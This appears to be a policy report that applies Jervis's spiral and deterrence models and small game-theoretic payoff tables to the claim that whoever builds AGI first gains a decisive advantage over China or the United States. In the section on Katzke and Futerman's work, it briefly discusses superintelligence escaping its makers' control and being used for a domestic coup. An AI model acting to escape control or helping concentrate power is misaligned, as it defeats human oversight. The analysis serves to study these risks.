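# The spiral model and the deterrence model applied to claims that AGI is decisive

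## Two accounts of how a rival answers a threat

The spiral model and the deterrence model are two accounts in international relations of how conflict between states grows. In the spiral model, states that want only security mistake each other's defensive moves for aggression. The deterrence model instead traces conflict to an ambitious state that doubts its rival's strength or resolve, so restraint invites exploitation. The American political scientist Robert Jervis compared the two in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), during a debate in Washington over whether firmness or conciliation was the better approach to the Soviet Union.

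People have been having a similar argument about artificial intelligence since about 2024. American officials, company heads and essayists have claimed that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, will gain a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. If China's leaders, who can hear these claims, mainly want to be safe, the claims may frighten them into a race they would otherwise have stayed out of. If they mean to get ahead whatever Washington does, the claims do little harm, but American hesitation does a lot.

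### The security dilemma

The spiral model starts from the fact that states have no government above them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares a state with a householder, who can put bars on the windows or move to a quieter street without alarming law-abiding people. States seldom have such options. For example, ships that guard one coast can also raid another. In this security dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. The political scientist John Herz named the dilemma in 1950. At about the same time, the historian Herbert Butterfield described how hard it is for people who know their own intentions are peaceful to grasp that others cannot see those intentions.

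The Anglo-German naval rivalry before the First World War is the usual example. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that if Germany's fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British fleet could threaten German colonies and trade in any quarrel, and the Germans knew it. Britain needed a big navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy threatened every other state with a coast or colonies, whatever Britain's intentions.

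Even a state that trusts its neighbour's current leaders may fear a later government, because leaders cannot bind their successors. So a security seeker, a state that prefers mutual restraint to racing for a lead, may still decide that it has to arm. The severity of this security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on how easily outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

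### How a spiral runs

Suppose two states, A and B, are both security seekers, and neither has aggressive aims toward the other. A's leaders grow nervous and build up their forces. They know they did this out of fear, and they assume that B's leaders know it too. But B's leaders don't know why A is arming. They see new weapons within reach of their territory and have to plan for their possible use, so they build up their own forces. A's leaders believe B had nothing to fear, so they conclude that its build-up shows hostile intent and add to their own forces again.

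A US Senate hearing in 1949 is a nearly pure example of this reasoning. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the senators that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. Senator Tom Connally agreed, saying that only burglars need worry about a law against burglary. On that view, a Soviet objection to the treaty could only be an admission of aggressive intent.

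A year later American troops were advancing towards the Yalu, the river between Korea and China. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) recounts that Acheson saw no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still mistakenly believed that it had had no cause for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility towards the United States.

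MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on Jervis's chapter, describes the same process as one of punishment. A state punishes its rival in the hope of better behaviour, gets worse behaviour, concludes that the punishment was too mild, and punishes harder. Two sides with only minor differences can end up at war this way. The handout therefore advises conciliation, since offering rewards is safer than punishing. It offers several explanations for why governments keep making this error: leaders flatter themselves about their own conduct, schoolbooks leave out the injuries a nation has done to others, and officials wrongly believe that most states give in when threatened.

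Some spirals involve no mistake. The MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, separates blunders like the one at the Yalu from what he calls tragedy. In a tragic spiral, a government knows that its measures will threaten and provoke others, but goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera would keep the name "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception and call the tragic kind a security dilemma conflict. Teaching officials how their rival sees them could prevent a blunder, but it wouldn't prevent a tragedy, because in that case they already know.

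### How restraint invites a challenge

In the deterrence model, B is instead an expansionist state that would take a lead over its rival even if mutual restraint were assured. B's leaders understand that A is content with what it has, so they are not afraid of A and are wondering how much they can get.

A's government makes a concession, expecting it to settle the quarrel. B's leaders believe their pressure produced it, so they press again, and A gives way again. Eventually A's government says it will fight over the next demand. B's leaders remember the earlier retreats and don't believe it. They press once more, and a war begins that neither side had planned for that week. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout identifies two errors here, compared with one in the spiral model. A wrongly expects gratitude for its concessions, and B wrongly expects A to be bluffing. The advice is therefore the opposite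 of the spiral theorist's, that a state should stand firm early because threats are safer than concessions.

The model's name causes trouble. Charles Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, complained that people often mistake the deterrence model for deterrence theory in general. Deterrence theory has little to say about how ambitious the adversary is or how it will interpret a concession. The deterrence model takes a position on all of this:

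- the adversary is highly expansionist;
- the two sides have few interests in common;
- the adversary knows that the defender is content with things as they are;
- the adversary takes concessions for weakness;
- a retreat on one issue damages the defender's credibility on the others.

Someone can therefore believe in nuclear deterrence, or in deterrent threats about AI, and still think the deterrence model is wrong about a particular rival. Glaser also points out that in this model the cause of conflict lies inside the rival state, in its leaders or its political system, and not in the absence of a world government.

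### What the two world wars do and do not illustrate

Jervis calls the spiral model the World War I model and ties the deterrence model to World War II, but he warns that neither war fits its model very well.

In the spiral model's account of 1914, the European powers armed out of fear of one another until a crisis in July led them into a catastrophic war. Jervis doubts this. The powers may have judged each other's intentions fairly accurately, and Germany would probably have gone to war even if it had known that Britain, France and Russia would all fight. Its leaders believed that they had to choose between world power and decline, and that time was against them. Glaser thinks that refuting the spiral account takes more than showing that Germany wanted to expand, or even that it provoked the war on purpose. A critic also has to show that insecurity was not the reason Germany wanted war.

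The 1930s look like a better fit for the deterrence model. Britain and France gave way to Hitler, and in the summer of 1939 he doubted that Britain would fight. Jervis grants that the appeasers misread Hitler completely, but thinks that if they had read him correctly, Britain and France would still have fought, only earlier and with better odds. They misread him partly because of the previous war. Many in Britain had come to see 1914 as a disaster of misunderstanding, a view close to the spiral model, so they were ready to believe that Hitler, who was an expansionist, had limited and legitimate grievances.

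A third case is more useful for testing the models. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Jervis says this was not a spiral, though it looks like one from outside. Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than allow that dominance. The threats and countermoves mostly revealed a clash of aims that already existed. Rising hostility is therefore not proof of a spiral, and evidence that Chinese effort followed American talk of winning AI is not enough to show that the talk caused a Chinese race.

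### A quarrel about intentions

Jervis argues that the two camps disagree mostly about the intentions of the particular state they face. Each camp could accept the other's model for an opponent that fits it. During the Cold War, those who favored firmness toward the Soviet Union thought it was expansionist, while those who favored conciliation thought it was frightened.

Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, once argued that the United States should build up arms if it was in doubt about Soviet intentions. If the Russians turned out to be aggressive, the arms would be needed; if they turned out to be peaceful, the only loss would be some money. On the deterrence model, this is simple prudence. On the spiral model, Perle left out the worst outcome, in which the Russians were peaceful until the build-up convinced them that the Americans were not. Restraint is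 also risky, because it may calm a frightened rival but may instead give an ambitious one a few years without opposition.

So it would help to know which kind of rival one has, and the MIT OpenCourseWare handout lists things to check. The first two are whether the other state wants more than it admits and whether it knows this about itself. Some aggressors forget each act of aggression as soon as they have finished it, and appeasing them may be the safer course. The others are whether its demands are legitimate, at least in its own eyes, whether it is strong enough to assume that a concession was a surrender, and whether what it gains will help it take more later. The last check matters a great deal in AI, because if a lead compounds into dominance, it is about the worst thing a country could give away to an expansionist.

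Jervis thinks states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. Threatening acts are dramatic, while cooperative ones can look as if nothing is happening. American statesmen drew few conclusions when the Soviet Union signed the 1955 treaty that restored Austria's independence, or when it withdrew its troops from Finland after the Second World War. Restraint can therefore fail because the other side doesn't notice it, a possibility that neither model covers.

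Jervis advises choosing policies that will not end in disaster if the guess about the rival is wrong. In practice, that means combining threats and a visible willingness to fight with promises and attention to the other side's interests. He admits that neither officials nor academics have worked out how to do this. In his 1976 chapter, he also makes an easier suggestion, quoted in Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, that people debating policy should ask themselves what the adversary could do that would count as evidence against their own view. Few participants in the AI debate have publicly answered that question.

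### Glaser's refinement

Jervis distinguishes the two models by how ambitious the rival is. Glaser also considers how insecure it is, and a state can have any combination of ambition and insecurity. He calls ambitious states "greedy" and the rest "not-greedy". He avoids "expansionist" because writers use it both for states that want more for its own sake and for states that expand because they are afraid. In this report, an expansionist state is always greedy in Glaser's sense, because it would take the lead even if mutual restraint were on offer.

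The spiral model describes a rival that is insecure and seeks only security, while the deterrence model describes an expansionist rival that feels safe. Both leave out the type that Glaser thinks matters most, the state that is both expansionist and insecure. A threat that restrains such a state also makes it more afraid, and a concession that reassures it may encourage it to expand. A state whose institutions weigh evidence poorly can talk itself into this condition. It may excuse its expansion as self-defence and come to believe the excuse, or fail to see that its own conduct brought about the alliances against it. Glaser notes that a rival of this type can call for much the same policy as a rival whose type is unknown, so Jervis's mixture of firmness and reassurance can apply here too. Greed and insecurity are also matters of degree, so a state may be slightly greedy and very frightened.

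Glaser's other amendment concerns how one country's policy changes another's. For Jervis, this happens mostly through what leaders come to believe, rightly or wrongly, about their opponents. Glaser adds that a policy can also change who wins internal debates in the other country. An American threat may help Chinese officials who already wanted a crash AGI programme, even if nobody in Beijing learns anything from it. An American concession may give those officials' opponents an argument against the programme. China's reaction therefore depends partly on which of its officials gain influence.

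"Fear Factor" (Glaser 2024), published in *Foreign Affairs*, applies the distinction between greedy and insecure rivals to China and Russia. The standard prescription for a greedy rival is to strengthen one's military advantages and communicate resolve. If the rival is insecure, policymakers have to consider the security dilemma before doing either.

### The claim that AGI is decisive

Definitions of AGI vary in how capable the AI must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and the paper suggests it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. People care about who builds AGI first because AGI could lead to superintelligence. If AI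 can do the work of improving AI, a country with AGI might get there quickly, and a lead of months could grow into one that rivals cannot close.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named that prize a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, who quotes the definition in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that people who favour racing rarely use the phrase. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the idea, wrote of "decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority". In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went beyond making a claim about AGI and recommended a programme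 like the Manhattan Project to acquire it.

Rendall and his co-authors quote President Donald Trump's slogan of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, or specify what the winner wins. An American voter might take it as a boast about industry, but a Chinese official whose job is to plan for bad cases could reasonably take it as a decisive-advantage claim, a public statement that the first to build AGI or superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The official could also note that Trump commands the world's most powerful armed forces and says that his country is ahead.

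During the Cold War, American advisers argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Its advocates said that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Jervis uses this debate to show how the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma. A state that can safely fall behind for a time can wait to see what its rival does, but a state that thinks it cannot will move first. People who call AGI decisive are likewise saying that nobody can safely fall behind in developing it.

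The claim that AGI would be decisive may be wrong. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose its will on either country. He also separates three claims that are usually made together: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing for it is the best American option even if rivals respond in kind. The spiral and deterrence models bear on the third claim because they concern how a rival responds to hearing that AGI is decisive, and a rival may act on that long before anyone learns whether it is true.

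### What each model predicts

A third possibility is that China's leaders want AI for their own reasons, such as economic growth or control at home, and pay only modest attention to what Americans say about AGI. Jervis's book gives this some support, since he found that actors exaggerate how central they are to other people's policies. But he also found that when a rival does something unwelcome, governments tend to attribute it to the rival's own desires and overlook the part that was a response to them. An American analyst could therefore either overestimate or underestimate how much China is responding to the United States.

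The predictions in the table differ most clearly before any provocation. Once the claim that AGI is decisive is public, a China that has begun to race out of fear and a China that was already racing out of ambition may look much alike. The same difficulty arose with Japan. An insecure expansionist, Glaser's neglected type, would fit more than one row because it would seek a lead from the start, race harder when threatened, and still take advantage of restraint.

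| Kind of rival | (a) Before any provocation | (b) After a claim or move to seek dominance | (c) After restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker (spiral model) | Develops AI but makes no drive for a decisive lead | Speeds up, grows more secretive, and treats the other side as the aggressor | Eases off or reciprocates, if it notices the restraint and believes it |
| Expansionist state (deterrence model) | Already seeks a lead, openly or in secret | Holds back or bargains if it sees strength and resolve behind the claim; otherwise carries on | Presses ahead, uses the time to catch up, and demands more |
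| State that follows its own domestic aims (neither model) | Pursues growth, industrial policy or control at home on its own timetable | Changes its rhetoric perhaps, its plans very little | Changes very little |

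## What calling AGI decisive does to each side's reasoning

Jervis argues that the security dilemma is severe only under some conditions. He calls the worst case "doubly dangerous": attack has the advantage, and offensive preparations look like defensive ones. Anyone who calls AGI decisive is saying that attack will have an overwhelming advantage. AI's military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart, so a government that believes AGI is decisive has reason to think it is in Jervis's worst case.

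### Why a belief in attack is dangerous

Jervis defines attack as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This depends partly on the cost of offsetting a rival's forces. Suppose a state can offset each dollar of its rival's offensive forces with fifty cents of its own. If the rival spends an extra $100 million, the state needs $50 million to restore its safety, the rival answers with $25 million, and the race soon dies out. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.20, each answer is bigger than the last and the race doesn't stop by itself. The advantage also depends on whether a state does better to strike first with the forces it has or to wait.

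If a lead in AGI were decisive, the country in second place could not catch up however much it spent, and nearly everything would depend on which country moved first.

Europe's armies acted on a milder version of this belief in 1914. Bismarck's wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and most governments expected the next war to go the same way. They recruited allies in advance and reacted sharply to each other's military budgets. Once war looked likely, both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain a lead that nobody could overcome. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Jervis thinks that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

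The navies of the same countries were in the same quarrel that summer, but they behaved differently from the armies because they held a different belief about attack. Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts made it hopeless to attack a fleet in its harbour, so each navy prepared to defend itself.

The belief also makes Germany's motives in 1914 hard to determine. Jervis argues that when attack looks so strong, war seems the best way both to expand and to protect a weakening position. In an AGI race, a frightened government and an ambitious one would likewise want the same chips and data centres.

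Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, lists ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely, and argues that a mistaken belief in easy conquest is dangerous in the same ten ways. He tests the theory on Europe and the United States since 1789 and on ancient China. He concludes that states' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence affect the risk of war even more than the actual balance does, and that states believe attack is dominant more often than it is.

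His reasoning about ratios shows why small changes become alarming. Suppose one state has twice its neighbour's forces, and then their positions reverse. This matters little if an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, but if one and a half times is enough, the first state can now be conquered. When conquest is easy, small gains also add up to larger ones and losses are hard to reverse, so states fight over things they would otherwise let go. Someone who thinks a few months' lead in AGI will settle the future has the same reason to treat a single shipment of chips as a matter of survival.

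Agreements also become harder to reach. Van Evera points out that states gain more from cheating when offense has the advantage, so they insist on tighter verification. But they also keep more secrets, which makes verification harder.

The political scientist James Fearon objected in a 1995 conference paper that easy conquest should make states more careful, because any war then carries a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but says that very few policymakers in history have reasoned that way. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* also challenges the standard view. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. As attack gains the advantage, their welfare first falls and then recovers somewhat. A claim that AGI gives a decisive advantage would belong at the far end of that range, where states may be better off than in the middle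 but war is still likely in the model.

### Fear and temptation in a small game

In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. As Jervis notes, the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which strongly biased the analysis.

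A government deciding whether to race for AGI has the same four outcomes to consider. Suppose it values them as follows, where s is what it gets if it holds back and its rival doesn't:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 | s |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

This state is a security seeker, since it prefers mutual restraint (3) to its own lead (2). But if it expects the rival to race, and s is below 1, it will race too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or an assurance game. Jervis illustrates it with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who would all prefer to share a stag may each chase a rabbit because they doubt the others will cooperate.

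Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival shows restraint, and suppose first that s is 0. On average, restraint is then worth 3p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing if the state thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to show restraint.

Now suppose the state's leaders become convinced that whoever loses the race will live at the winner's mercy, and s drops to −8. Restraint is now worth 3p − 8(1 − p), or 11p − 8, and racing is still worth p + 1. The two are equal when p is 90%. If the leaders think there is a 70% chance that the rival will hold back, they would have held back before but will race now, even though they are no greedier, they still like mutual restraint best, and the rival hasn't done anything.

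A belief that AGI is decisive can also raise the value of racing alone. If s is 0 again and that value rises from 2 to 4, racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is 1 more than restraint whatever p is. No degree of trust now makes restraint the better choice, so the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The state wants a lead even if its rival is certain to hold back, so it has become expansionist without any change in its character. Van Evera similarly thinks that easy conquest tempts even quite benign powers.

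| What the leaders believe | Racing alone | Restraining while the rival races | Trust needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead is useful and coming second is bearable | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Coming second is a catastrophe | 2 | −8 | 90% |
| A lead is nearly as good as mutual restraint | 2.9 | 0 | 91% |
| A lead is better than mutual restraint | 4 | 0 | No amount is enough |

Reassurance and inspection help when a rival is afraid, as in the spiral model, because both raise p. They do nothing to restrain a rival that is tempted, as in the deterrence model. Restraining that rival requires making it less rewarding to race alone, for instance by convincing its leaders that their lead would not last. The middle rows of the table show how outsiders could misread a government's motives. A government that demands near-certainty before it will hold back may be terrified, or it may be close to preferring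 the lead.

Some of what looks like temptation is fear of a rival's future governments, which no promise of restraint can bind. A state with that fear would stop racing if it had a permanent guarantee of restraint, but nobody can give it one.

Jervis concluded from games like these that a state that wants its rival to cooperate should understate what it would gain by exploiting the rival and what it would lose if the rival exploited it, and should stress the gains from cooperation and the costs of deadlock. An American official who says that the winner of the AGI race will dominate the world overstates, or at least advertises, both that gain and that loss. Chinese listeners who believe the official may revise their own s and prize. Even those who don't believe it may conclude that the Americans do, and lower their estimate of p.

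Jervis saw a danger in his own advice, which is that a rival who decides a state has little choice but to cooperate can threaten to defect unless it gets something extra. Someone who thinks China is ambitious could therefore defend loud talk of winning as a way to show that the United States is not desperate for a deal.

### Two models that disagree about the prize

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the racers' assumptions and argue that these make racing a mistake. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They write about superintelligence rather than AGI because a country could invent AGI second and still profit from spreading it through its economy. They think superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it brought a sudden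 leap, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and only if it defeated nuclear deterrence.

On those assumptions, a country that races faces danger at each stage. Its rivals see a threat to their survival and have reason to attack its data centres before the project is finished. They would have no such reason if they didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. They also wouldn't attack if the project stayed secret, which Katzke and Futerman think unlikely at the scale required, or if they expected to win themselves, in which case the race is very close and leaves no time for safety. A country that outpaces its rivals then has to control a system that can defeat the armies of great powers. An AI improving fast enough to leave every competitor behind is also improving too fast for anyone to develop new ways to control it. If its makers do control it,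 they have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which makes a coup far more likely.

So winning alone isn't worth much. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and restraining alone 0. (Their printed table matches their text only if each pair lists the second player's payoff first.) With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. That is why they think verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation".

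The 11% threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for restraining alone. Katzke and Futerman say that a state needs less trust as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. That is true, but a state also needs more trust as coming second gets worse, and they describe being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If restraining alone is worth −71, the threshold is 90% again.

One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples requires a level of trust much closer to 90% than to 11%. In it, the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system, which it regards as equally disastrous. A state that cares only about survival would therefore build, unless it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show why a realist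 state might race despite the danger to humanity. They reply that racing is dangerous enough for both countries to prefer mutual restraint, but in this example even a country with that preference would need a great deal of trust in the other before holding back.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026, RAND) starts from the opposite assumption. In its model, the United States and China play a prisoner's dilemma once. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other, so both sabotage.

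Root then makes the game more realistic in stages, first adding "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, then letting the countries play repeatedly, then allowing preemptive strikes. Each change makes competition more attractive and the situation less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, which in ordinary game theory can support cooperation because each player can punish the other later for cheating now. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation on stopping the spread of dangerous AI systems only when he adds cumulative risks from that spread, from misuse, or from AI that doesn't do what its makers want.

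A third model shows why the spiral and deterrence models disagree. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. Each country chooses between careful and accelerated development, and if either accelerates, each loses c because of the added risk of catastrophe. A country that stays careful while its rival accelerates still has some chance, x, of coming first, but less than half.

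Accelerating improves a country's chances by 0.5 − x, so the reward for it is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this reward is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, as in Root's first game. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game with the structure of Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. These payoffs also imply that the trust a country needs before it will stay careful equals the reward divided by c.

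Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, x is a quarter, and the shared cost is 50. The reward for accelerating is a quarter of 80, which is 20, so a country needs 40% confidence in its rival. If both governments come to think that second place is worth −60, the reward doubles to 40 and they need 80% confidence. If they also raise the value of first place to 160, the reward is 55, which exceeds the shared cost, so even complete confidence is not enough. In this model, fear and temptation always grow together, because both depend on the gap between first and second place. Abraham and her colleagues assume that B is positive because the loser still gets to use AGI, but people who call AGI decisive would dispute that.

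Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries keep investing until AGI arrives. Even if the prize exceeds the shared risk, restraint can survive when careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. In that situation, persuading a government that AGI is close undermines restraint in the same way as persuading it that AGI is decisive.

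Root agrees with Katzke and Futerman more than their opening games suggest. Both find that shared danger makes restraint possible. They differ over whether the danger comes with the prize, as Katzke and Futerman argue, or is separate, so that leaders may or may not take it into account. Katzke and Futerman's argument about loss of control is good, because a lead that appears overnight would be hard to manage safely. Their argument about power at home is a weaker guide to what governments will do. Concentrated power harms a liberal democracy, but rulers who expect to hold that power may not see it as harmful at all. A leader who believes in the prize and doubts the danger will be playing Root's first game.

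### Whether AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence

All of these numbers depend on how bad it would be to come second, which for nuclear powers depends largely on whether their weapons would still protect them. Jervis treats nuclear deterrence as equivalent to a world where defence has the advantage. Neither side can block an attack, but each can protect, at modest cost, enough weapons to retaliate, without having to match every increase in the other's forces.

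An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the first country to get AGI would have an almost permanent monopoly, so mutual assured destruction would no longer deter anyone. Washington and Beijing would be in a "suicide region", where both know that the technology is unsafe but fear losing the race more. The essay concludes that it is rational to ignore the risk of extinction, because everyone shares it but only the winner gets supremacy.

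That conclusion holds only if the rival is going to race anyway. In the model by Abraham and her colleagues, one accelerating country is enough to expose both to the full shared danger, so a country that is sure its rival will accelerate adds none by joining in. If it isn't sure, its own choice may decide whether the danger arises. The essay also assumes that losing is worse than a mutual race. If leaders thought a mutual race was the worst outcome, they would be playing what Jervis calls Chicken, and each would try to look committed to racing so that the other gave way.

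In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon denies that AGI would end deterrence. He says that to do so, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon doesn't think even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can make this harder with decoys. A cyberattack on the defender's command systems would probably work only for a time, so the attacker would still need bombs or a change of government to make the disarmament last. The defender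 can also disconnect its most important systems from outside networks.

Perfect missile defence has similar problems, since missiles can change course unpredictably and decoys are cheap. Even if it worked, Fearon thinks a desperate state could smuggle in small nuclear devices, just as smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them.

Fearon's main example of how nuclear weapons help a weak country is North Korea. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority hasn't noticeably helped the United States make it give them up. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A country with AGI might be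 far richer and better armed, but it could still lose a confrontation with a nuclear power that cared more about the outcome.

If Fearon is right, coming second in AGI would be bad but not fatal for the United States or China. In the small game, s would stay closer to 0 than to −8. His argument is strongest on invasion and conquest. He allows that better targeting could help China seize Taiwan, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare could matter a lot in the short run. He also says he has no considered view on AI that acts against human wishes.

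The transition might be more dangerous than the end state. Fearon expects threatened states to protect their deterrents, but he grants that how quickly they do so depends on politics and organisation, and Katzke and Futerman's whole case concerns a sudden leap. Some of the remedies he mentions, such as hiding nuclear weapons in a rival's cities to preserve deterrence, would themselves be frightening. Fearon accepts that even if states restored assured destruction, they could go through a costly and dangerous arms race on the way.

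### Acting on a belief that may be false

In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND asks what would have to happen for the AI race to cause a war. National leaders would need a motive for using force, which fear of a rival's AGI might give them, and they would have to decide that attacking was a good idea. Both depend on what leaders expect AGI to do and when they expect it. Mueller therefore thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI's effects matter more for deterrence and stability than the effects themselves. The collection's editors write in their introduction that a disarming strike made possible by AGI may be a technical fantasy, but a government that fears its rival will soon be capable of one could still attack to prevent it.

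Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, because few leaders would think its advantages worth the risks. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. But an attack to stop an AGI project wouldn't have to be nuclear, and Mueller's argument also covers governments that turn to sabotage or cyberattack. Bismarck called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", but he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

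Jervis found the same gap between beliefs and facts in the nuclear arms race. Once each side could retaliate after any attack, extra warheads had little military use. But if either side believed superiority mattered, it would, because the side that thought itself ahead would be more likely to stand firm. He thought other countries took their views mostly from the American debate. He doubted that allies and neutrals would have judged the superpowers by the size of their stockpiles if most American spokesmen had said that anything beyond a secure ability to retaliate was a waste of money. American officials could likewise say that AGI won't cancel nuclear deterrence, but a rival would have reason to doubt them while their government was racing to build it.

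True beliefs can be dangerous as well. In the 1950s both superpowers relied on vulnerable bombers and missiles, which gave each a reason to strike first. Jervis thought the decade would have been more hazardous if leaders had understood this. Understanding it eventually helped, because it gave people a reason to replace the vulnerable weapons. A correct warning that AGI will be decisive could likewise make the next few years more dangerous, unless governments have a way to make second place safer.

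Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose roughly that in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In the small game, this would raise s back from −8 towards 0 and reduce the trust the United States needs before it can hold back. It would do less to restrain an American government tempted by the prize. Jervis, however, thought that a state's invulnerability helps cooperation only if the state can't use it to menace others. Hardened data centres would probably meet that condition, but some of the forces built to counter Chinese AI might not.

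## The case that decisive-advantage claims create the race they predict

If beliefs about AGI can be dangerous even when they are false, it matters who spreads them and who is listening. Since 2024 a small group of writers has argued that Americans who call AGI decisive are helping to bring about the Chinese race they warn against. Their argument has four steps:

1. China's leaders were not racing for AGI on their own account.
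2. American claims, and the policies Americans justify with them, tell Beijing that the United States would use a lead against China.
3. Beijing therefore speeds up.
4. Washington takes this as proof that China was ambitious all along, and responds with more of the same.

Werner's essay *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (*Palladium*, 2024) describes the whole loop by which claims of a decisive advantage create the race they predict. She says that AI companies aim their warnings at regulators and security officials in Washington, but that China "is an audience too".

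Most of these writers rely on one Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for the first step, so their agreement is less independent than it looks, though they may well be right about China. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite his work, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026).

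### What Americans say a lead is for

The essays themselves readily support the second step. In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI, block its adversaries' access to chips, and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits with countries that supported it. Its worst adversaries would end up "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", which meant giving up competition with the democracies. The technology analyst Paul Triolo quotes this passage in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) and predicts that people who expect the plan to work will be unpleasantly surprised. Rendall and colleagues similarly doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. They read him as assuming that the United States could either intimidate Beijing into accepting an American safety regime or disarm and overthrow the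 Chinese government with tolerable losses.

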